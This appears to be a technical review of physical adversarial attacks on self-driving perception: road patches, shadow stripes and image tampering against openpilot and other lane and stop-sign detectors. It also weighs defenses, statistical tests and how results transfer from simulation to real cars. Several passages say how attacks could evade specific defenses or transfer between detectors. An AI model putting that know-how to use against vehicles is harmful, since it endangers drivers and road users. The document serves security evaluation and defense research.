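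### An alarm for altered images

Sahu and colleagues built AD², a network that detects tampering with camera images. It takes images from three cameras with overlapping views at two consecutive moments. One part checks whether the three views agree, and another checks whether the newer images are consistent with the earlier ones. AD² then labels the images as normal or as showing one of the three attacks the researchers had used in CARLA.

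They tested it on 4,450 samples from a route not used in training. It labeled all of them correctly, including 1,780 normal ones, and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a graphics processor. That delay is negligible for software that receives a new image every 50 milliseconds.

The test is too small to show that false alarms would be rare on the road. By the same 3/*n* rule, a perfect score on 1,780 normal samples is compatible with a false alarm rate of about 0.17%. At 20 images a second, that would be about two false alarms a minute. CyberDet, the most accurate of the alternatives tested, mislabeled 2.5% of normal samples, or 30 a minute at that rate.

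The researchers recorded images while Transfuser drove, added the attacks to create test samples, and ran AD² on them. AD² did not steer or stop the car. The researchers suggest that an alarm could switch the car to a backup controller that parks it safely, but leave this to future work.

AD² was also trained to recognize the same three attacks it was tested on, and none of them involved road markings. A patch on the road looks like a real object to all three cameras and moves smoothly through the images as the car approaches, so checking for consistency between views would be unlikely to flag it.

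### Why the share of corrected images is not enough

If a defense corrects 60% of the images during an attack, the car may or may not stay in its lane, depending on when the corrections happen and how the software steers after each one.

The earlier drift formula can show how much this matters. The calculation assumes that the car travels at 20 m/s, with the same steering ratio, wheelbase and steering limit as before, and that the driver does nothing. It also assumes that each image affects the steering only until the next one arrives, and that in every uncorrected image the attack turns the steering in the same direction at the full permitted rate. Without a defense, the car leaves a local lane in about 0.73 seconds.

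If the corrections are evenly spread and merely hold the steering where it is, the steering turns at 40% of the full rate on average. Drift is proportional to this rate and to the cube of time, so the car leaves its lane after

$$t = \frac{0.73}{(1 - 0.6)^{1/3}} \approx 0.99\ \text{s}$$

If each correction instead turns the steering back at the same rate, the error never builds up, because in every five images the steering turns away for two and can turn back for three.

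| How the 60% of corrections work | Time until the car leaves a local lane |
|---|---|
| Attack lasts 40 images, with the 16 uncorrected ones first and in a row | 0.73 s |
| Evenly spread, and each holds the steering | 0.99 s |
| Evenly spread, and each steers back at the full rate | The car stays in its lane |

A defense would have to correct about 97.5% of images to give the driver the usual 2.5 seconds to react if each correction only holds the steering where it is. Correcting half of the images is enough if each correction steers back at the full rate and the corrected images are evenly spread.

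After a filter removes the false line, the software can steer back if the detector finds the real lane, but might hold its course if the detector finds no real line. The frame-level results in the shadow study don't show which happens. Even if the detector finds the real lane, a defense that corrected 45% of images, the best result for JPEG compression, would only delay the car from leaving the lane until about 1.6 seconds.

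The study's percentages also combine results from many stripes. A success rate of 60% could mean that a defense works on 60% of the images of every stripe, or that it always works on 60% of stripes and never on the rest. In the second case, an attacker who knew the defense could use a stripe it never works on.

### Defenses that change the steering

The planner in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* changes how openpilot responds to the detected lane, without altering the camera image. The system estimates how uncertain the detection is, and the planner and controller adapt to that uncertainty. The system also stores earlier results.

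In a test on recorded images of a straight four-lane highway, the attack moved a car running the original openpilot more than 1.5 m sideways. The defense reduced this deviation by about 66.8%. When there was no attack, openpilot kept the car in the center of the lane with or without the defense.

This is a large improvement, but the percentage alone doesn't show whether the car stayed in its lane. A deviation of 1.5 m would shrink to about 0.5 m, which is within the highway threshold of 0.735 m but beyond the local-road threshold of 0.285 m. If the original deviation were more than about 2.2 m, the defended car would cross the highway threshold too.

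A straight road is also an easy test of normal driving, because a planner that responds weakly to the detected lane can still do well on it. The same planner may do badly on a curve, where it has to follow the lane promptly.

This defense works best when an attack makes the detector less certain. A pattern that produced a false lane with low uncertainty would be less likely to make the planner change the steering, and an attacker who knew about the defense could search for such a pattern.

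The attacks by Sahu and colleagues also provide a rough test of a defense in a simulated moving car. Unlike Transfuser, Interfuser has a safety controller that restricts the driving model's actions. When the researchers blurred every image, Transfuser's driving score fell from 100 to 0.13 and Interfuser's from 74.24 to 1.47. When they blurred every eleventh image, Transfuser scored 36 and Interfuser 70. The researchers attribute Interfuser's smaller drops to the safety controller, but the two models also differ in other ways.

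The safety controller did not keep Interfuser in its lane under constant blurring. Interfuser's average distance from the lane center was 5.13 m, compared with 1.47 m for Transfuser. The controller also made driving worse when there was no attack. Interfuser drove slowly, stopped unnecessarily and ran out of time after 74.24% of the route. But it finished the route in 16 of the 18 attacked conditions, so chance may explain much of the difference between individual scores.

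### Checking the camera against a map or LiDAR

A second source of lane information could expose a false lane even if the detector reported it with high confidence. Sato and colleagues discuss using LiDAR or high-definition maps but tested neither. LiDAR can detect lane markings because paint and asphalt reflect its laser differently, so it should be good at telling paint from a stripe of sunlight. The shadow study leaves combining sensors in this way to future work.

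Sato and colleagues considered maps more practical than LiDAR for driver-assistance systems, because LiDAR was expensive and few cars with these systems had it. A map would have to be accurate and up to date, and the car would have to determine its own position and heading precisely. Errors in any of these, or ordinary mistakes by the lane detector, could cause false alarms.

The local-road threshold shows how precise this check would have to be. If it tolerated a difference of 0.5 m, an attack could shift the detected lane by that much undetected, and a car that centered itself in the false lane would be well past the 0.285 m threshold. A stricter limit would catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms, because an error of only 1 degree in the car's heading shifts the expected position of a line 20 m ahead by 0.35 m. Comparing the lines closer to the car would reduce the effect of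 heading errors, but the check would detect a bend in the lane later.

### What a defense test needs

A defense needs far more testing in normal driving than under attack, because most drivers will never encounter an attack. The full comma2k19 dataset contains 33 hours of driving, about 300 times as much as the 40 clips. If an alarm stayed silent for all 33 hours, the true rate could still be as high as one false alarm every 11 hours, but this would be much stronger evidence than silence over a few minutes. If a defense changes the steering, testers also need to run closed-loop drives on curves, worn markings and roads with real repairs, and record how far the car strays from its usual path.

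Testers also have to add the defense's processing time to the simulation. Otherwise, a slow defense appears to add no delay in a simulator that waits for the software, as LGSVL and CARLA did.

The test must also include what the car does after an alarm. Under the assumptions above, the car has drifted only 9 cm after half a second, but its steering is already turned and it is heading out of the lane. If the defense then steers back at the full permitted rate, the car's drift still reaches about 1.06 m before it starts to return. To keep the car within the local-road threshold, the defense has to start steering back within about 0.32 seconds, or six images.

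When the software detects an attack, it has to steer back or slow down by itself, because a warned driver may act too late. Suppose the alarm sounds after 0.3 seconds, and the software straightens the wheels and waits for the driver. The car still points slightly to one side, so it is about 1 m off course when the driver acts 2.5 seconds later. A test should include a false alarm in traffic to show whether steering or slowing down automatically is safe.

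Finally, the attacker in the test should know about the defense and design the pattern to get past it. This matters most when a defense appears to work. Sahu and colleagues argue that such an attack on AD² would be difficult, because it would need very precise sound or electromagnetic signals despite background noise. That argument does not apply to a printed patch, which an attacker can redesign and test many times before putting it on a road.

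Testers could do some of this work in real cars without putting a pattern on the road. They could run an alarm silently during normal drives and count its false alarms. Trace injection, the method used in the Camry, replaces the lane detector's output, so it could not test an image filter or a retrained detector. It could test a planner that allows for uncertainty, if the recording included the detector's uncertainty.

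## How well do results carry from one setting to another?

A pattern that steers a simulated car out of its lane could fail on a road for several unrelated reasons. The detector's error may not last long enough to move the car. The printed pattern may look different from the digital one. The real car may respond differently to the same steering command or run a different version of the software. To measure one of these effects, researchers have to change one thing and keep the rest the same. The two lane studies that used the most settings changed several things with each new setting.

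### What changed between settings

Sato and colleagues tested the dirty road patch in four settings.

| Setting | Openpilot version | Patch length | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion-model replay | 0.7.0, with further tests on 0.6.6 and 0.5.9 | 24 to 36 m | Time until the car leaves its lane |
| Simulator | 0.6.6 | 70 m | Collision |
| Scaled road | Probably 0.7.0 | Equivalent to 12 m | Requested steering angle |
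| Real Camry | Not reported | No patch; lane lines recorded in the simulator | Collision |

The success rates in replay, in the simulator and in the Camry were all close to 100%, but they come from different patches and software, so they provide little evidence of whether results transfer. A patch as short as the one on the scaled road worked in only 66.25% of replay scenarios. The study's only close comparison is between the steering angles that openpilot requested for the digital patch (23.4 degrees) and the printed one (24.5 degrees).

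A rougher comparison is possible between replay and the simulator, because the researchers used version 0.6.6 in both. In replay, the average success time was 0.940 seconds. In the simulator it was 0.97 seconds on the highway and 1.36 seconds on the local road, but the second figure is the time the car took to drift 0.55 m into the truck. If drift grows with the cube of time, as in the earlier estimate, the car passed the local-road threshold of 0.285 m after about

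$$1.36 \times \left(\frac{0.285}{0.55}\right)^{1/3} \approx 1.09\ \text{s}$$

The attack was between 3% and 16% slower in the simulator than in the replay. The two results agree fairly well, although the simulated patch was two to three times as long and the replay average mixes highways with local roads.

The settings in *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* overlap even less. The frame tests used CLRerNet, HybridNets and TwinLiteNet, while every later test used openpilot 0.9.5. The simulator runs covered all three scenarios, but the scaled-road tests covered only the oncoming-vehicle scenario, and the Civic tests covered only the roadside scenario.

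Openpilot made the same errors in the same order on the scaled road and in the Civic. It first mistook one stripe for a lane line, then both, and finally placed the lane between them. This is some evidence that the same error occurs under both lamps and sunlight. The researchers could have covered one of the two openings and repeated the run to check their simulator finding that a single stripe is not enough.

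The Civic test differed too much from the simulated roadside scenario for the car's collision to confirm the simulated results. In the 2026 version of the study, the researchers report results for simulated stripes 25 to 35 m long and describe the risk in this scenario as low except at 35 and 60 mph. The Civic's stripes were no longer than about 18.5 m, its lane was only 1.6 m wide, and the researchers don't report the car's speed.

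### From a wrong detection to a wrong drive

Sato and Chen came closest to isolating the relationship between a lane detector's accuracy and the car's deviation. They measured both on the same clips, under the same attacks, and found almost no relationship. The comparison in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* is looser because the researchers used different recordings and patch widths for the two measurements. They also steered toward the midpoint of the two detected lines, whereas openpilot 0.7.0 blends that midpoint with a path its network predicts directly.

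Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, linked the two steps more closely, though they studied stop signs. They printed full-size signs with patches meant to hide them from a detector, filmed them along a real road from 45 m to 4 m away, and measured how often each detector missed them in nine distance ranges. Then they drove a simulated car toward a stop sign and randomly deleted detections of the sign at the measured rates. The rest of the driving software handled tracking, planning and braking.

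In tests of five combinations of attack and detector, average miss rates ranged from 5.2% to 71.2%, but the car never passed the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph, with 10 runs at each speed.

The distance at which the misses happened partly explains this. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 m to stop. One attack on the detector YOLOv3 often hid the sign at longer distances, but between 15 and 20 m the detector still found it in 90.4% of images, which was soon enough to brake.

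The highest miss rate, 71.2% for the detector YOLOv2, has a simpler explanation. YOLOv2 rarely detected a clean sign from a distance either.

| Distance | Clean sign detected | Attacked sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

A clean sign scored the same way has a miss rate of 66.4%. Between 5 and 20 m, the range that matters most for braking with this detector, YOLOv2 missed the attacked sign in 33.1% of images and the clean sign in 32.5%. The attack had almost no effect at that range, so there was little to carry over into driving. A benign run is as necessary in frame tests as in driving tests.

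Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the distances at which a miss can affect braking. Across six combinations of attack and speed, violations rose from 0% to an average of about 72%. For YOLOv2, the first of their two changes raised violations at 25 mph from 0% to 90%, although the overall miss rate rose only from 71.2% to 74.2%. The miss rate between 5 and 20 m rose from 33.1% to 54.7%, so it predicted the car's behavior much better than the overall rate did.

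Their original result of no violations also depends on how the car brakes. Stopping from 30 mph in 15 m requires hard braking, at about 6 m/s². In a later test at 35 mph, they had the car brake at 3.4 m/s² and used tracker settings from two self-driving systems. One of the original attacks then caused violations in 20% of runs when the tracker dropped a sign after six missed images in a row, and in 50% when it dropped the sign after five. With hard braking, the same attack caused none under either setting. A car that brakes at 3.4 m/s² needs about 36 m to stop from 35 mph, and at that distance this attack hid the sign in nearly every image.

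Two tables in Wang and colleagues' paper contradict each other, which is another reason for caution. In one, the car never ran a clean sign at any of the three speeds. The other leaves out YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph, although Wang and colleagues say they excluded only cases in which the car did run a clean sign.

Deleting detections at random also assumes that each miss is independent of the last. Suppose a detector misses a sign in 65% of images and the tracker drops the sign after six misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the sign in all of six given consecutive images is only about 8%. On a road, neighboring images look alike, so misses probably come in longer runs, and the simulation may have understated the attacks' effect.

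The stop-sign percentages don't apply to lanes. A few good detections at the right distance can be enough to stop a car at a sign, while a lane detector has to be wrong for about 15 images in a row before openpilot 0.7.0 leaves its lane. In both cases, the timing of the errors matters more than their average rate.

### From a digital pattern to a printed one

The two steering angles that Sato and colleagues reported are the closest comparison of this kind for a road pattern. The patch design and the camera's position relative to it stayed the same, but the printing, light, camera and road scale changed.

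But they compared a predicted angle with an observed one at a single position. They measured the printed patch from 45 positions but report only the observed angles. Predicted angles for those positions would have shown whether the match gets worse closer to the patch or toward the edge of the lane.

A good match in one place, or on average, can hide large errors elsewhere. If the predicted angle were 10 degrees too large at half of the positions and 10 degrees too small at the other half, the average would match perfectly even though every prediction was wrong.

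### A small car and its digital twin

*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) came closest to moving from simulation to a physical vehicle while keeping everything else the same. The researchers used a Donkey Car, a self-driving car at 1:16 scale, and its digital twin, a simulated copy on a simulated track. Three lane-keeping networks, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, drove both cars. The researchers matched the simulated camera to the real one and calibrated the real car's steering so that the maximum angle was 25 degrees in both.

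The steering angles did not differ significantly between the two settings, but the cars' paths and the networks' uncertainty did. The close match between 23.4 and 24.5 degrees for the dirty road patch is therefore weaker evidence about a moving car than it first appears.

Some of the difference in paths may come from how the researchers measured them. The simulator gives the car's exact distance from the center of the road. The real car had no sensor for this, so another network, trained on simulated images restyled to look real, estimated the distance from camera images. The researchers checked these estimates against positions labeled by people, but any remaining error would make the two paths look less alike.

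The researchers also compared failures in 642 simulations with altered images. Ordinary image corruptions caused more failures, and more severe ones, on the physical car than in the simulator. Adversarial attacks caused more failures in the simulator, and those failures did not correlate with the ones on the real track. Because the simulator produced too few failures in one case and too many in the other, a tester can't correct simulated results with a single factor.

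The results from Stocco and colleagues do not show that road patterns are generally weaker in reality than in simulation. They describe simulated images as easier to corrupt, so their attacks apparently changed images rather than the track. Their car was small and slow, and its networks computed steering directly instead of detecting lane lines. Nguyen and colleagues projected false lane lines in front of a similarly small car, which is closer to an attack on a road, but they ran no matching simulation.

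The Camry trial could have allowed a comparison of simulated and real paths for a full-size car, but Sato and colleagues report the Camry's collisions and not its path. Openpilot received the same false lane lines at the same speed in the simulator and in the Camry, so any difference between the two paths would have come from the car, its controls or the timing. A record of how far and how quickly the Camry moved sideways would show whether the simulated car responded too sharply.

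### From one detector to another

An attack method can carry over to a new detector even if a pattern made for another detector does not. Sato and colleagues designed patches for three versions of openpilot. The patches succeeded in 90% to 100% of scenarios on the version they were designed for, which suggests that all three versions' detectors had the same kind of weakness. On the other two versions, they succeeded in only 63% of scenarios on average.

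This is the most controlled test of transfer between versions, because the researchers apparently changed only the detector and kept the recordings, motion model and thresholds. But transfer rates for individual pairs of versions may differ greatly from the average. The detector in version 0.6.6 has 4.2 million weights in 124 layers, and the one in 0.7.0 is slightly smaller. The detector in 0.5.9 has 1.6 million weights in 49 layers and a simpler way of carrying information between images. If patches transferred between the two similar detectors 90% of the time, the four combinations involving 0.5.9 would average only about 50%.

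It is also unclear how much of the 63% depends on the pattern's design. A plain white line, placed as effectively as possible over the same 36 m of road, took version 0.7.0 out of its lane in 53.75% of scenarios, only slightly less often than the reused patches did.

Attacks seem to transfer better between different types of detector in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*. The researchers tested every pattern on all four detectors, running 40 highway scenarios for each combination. The table covers patches designed with full access to a detector and lines designed by querying one. It counts lane departures in either direction, and each figure for other detectors is the average across the three that the pattern was not designed against.

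| Detector steering the car | Patch designed for it | Patch designed for another detector | Line designed for it | Line designed for another detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 98% | 85% | 95% | 78% |
| SCNN | 98% | 85% | 70% | 70% |
| UltraFast | 90% | 89% | 93% | 74% |
| PolyLaneNet | 78% | 71% | 48% | 74% |

A line designed for LaneATT succeeded against PolyLaneNet in 90% of scenarios, compared with 48% for lines designed for PolyLaneNet itself. PolyLaneNet had therefore seemed the hardest to steer out of its lane in the original test partly because the search failed to find the lines that would work. The researchers acknowledge the vulnerability and suggest that PolyLaneNet's robustness makes attacks on it harder to generate. That difficulty offers little protection in practice, because an attacker could design the line for another detector.

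The success of patches designed only by querying a detector depended more on the detector in the car than on the one used for the design. Success rates were 88% to 95% against LaneATT and 38% to 43% against PolyLaneNet, whichever detector the researchers had queried. Perhaps any patch of that size with white stains would do nearly as well. Testers could find out by driving over patches with the same amount of white arranged at random. Without that control, a high transfer rate could mean either that the pattern works on many detectors or that the detectors are easily disturbed.

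### From lane lines to a predicted path

Transfer between software versions also depends on what the software does with the detected lines. In simplified form, openpilot 0.7.0 steers toward

$$y = w\,c + (1 - w)\,p$$

where *c* is the midpoint of the detected lane lines, *p* is the path that the network predicts directly, and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the network's confidence. If a pattern shifts the detected lane by 1 m but leaves the predicted path alone, a weight of 0.5 moves the car's target by 0.5 m.

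The driving tests with LaneATT and the other three detectors correspond to a weight of 1, because those detectors supply no predicted path. The newer software that Goff and colleagues describe corresponds to a weight of 0, because it uses lane lines only for display.

A pattern could still affect software that steers only by the predicted path, because the same network computes the lane lines and the path from the same image. When Sato and colleagues showed openpilot the printed patch, both the detected lines and the desired path curved to the left. They don't separate the contribution of the predicted path, so we can't tell from their result how the patch would affect software that uses only that path.

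The 63% average comes from three detectors of about the same period, the newest of which comma.ai released in December 2019, so it can't be used to predict results for current openpilot. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* reports results for openpilot 0.9.7, but it uses different patches and a different simulator, so it doesn't show whether the older patches still work.

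The shadow study tested openpilot 0.9.5. The researchers describe the lane shown on openpilot's screen but don't say how that version chose its path. The displayed lane explains why the Civic hit the barriers if openpilot steered by lane lines, but if it steered by a predicted path, the stripes must have affected that path too. Openpilot's code is public, so researchers can check which method a version uses and report it with the version number.

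### A study that would measure transfer

Researchers could measure all of these effects with one car, one closed course and one set of patterns, changing as little as possible in each comparison.

| Comparison | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of the printed pattern, and photographs of the empty road with the pattern drawn in | Printing and light on the pattern | Camera positions and software |
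| The same photographs processed by several openpilot versions | Software | Images |
| Real car and simulated car, both given the same recorded lane lines | The car's response | Input to the steering controller |
| Real car and simulated car, both driving toward the pattern | Camera images and the car's response | Pattern, software, speed and starting position |

For the first two comparisons, a person would drive the car along several straight paths at different distances from the lane center while openpilot recorded its output without steering. The driver would alternate passes with and without the printed pattern to keep the light similar. A precise satellite receiver would record the car's position so the researchers could draw the digital pattern in the right place on the photographs of the empty road. They could then compare the desired curvature image by image, as well as how long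 each error lasted.

Before testing openpilot on any pattern, the researchers would give the real and simulated cars the same steering commands on an empty road and adjust the simulated car's delay and turning response until the two paths matched. They would then simulate every pattern and publish the predictions before the real drives, so they couldn't adjust the simulator to fit the results.

The set should include patterns that fail or barely succeed in simulation. If every pattern succeeds in every setting, as the dirty road patches nearly did, the researchers can't tell whether the simulator separates strong patterns from weak ones. The set should also include random stains and natural shadows as controls. Stocco and colleagues found that using the networks' uncertainty in simulation could halve the number of physical tests. The same measure might help the researchers decide which patterns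 to drive over.

Testing 30 patterns with three drives each would be more useful than testing one pattern with 90 drives, because repeats of one pattern show only how consistent the car is. Suppose the simulator and the road agree on 20 of the 30 patterns, and on nine of the other 10 the car leaves its lane only in the simulator. If the attack were equally likely to succeed in both settings, a split that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time, so this result would be good evidence that the simulator overstates how well the attack works.

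Measuring lateral deviation would provide more information than counting successes. If the difference between real and simulated deviation has a standard deviation of 0.2 m across the 30 patterns, the researchers could estimate the average difference to within about 0.07 m, a quarter of the local-road threshold.

For these tests, the researchers could mark a lane in the middle of a wide paved area, with nothing for the car to hit, and have a safety driver take over once the car had gone a set distance past the line. They would start near 28 mph, the lowest speed at which openpilot engaged on the Camry, and use those drives to calibrate the simulator. They would then use the simulator to predict the results at 40 mph before driving at that speed. If the predictions were accurate, there would be more reason to trust the simulator at 65 mph, where a real test would be much more dangerous.
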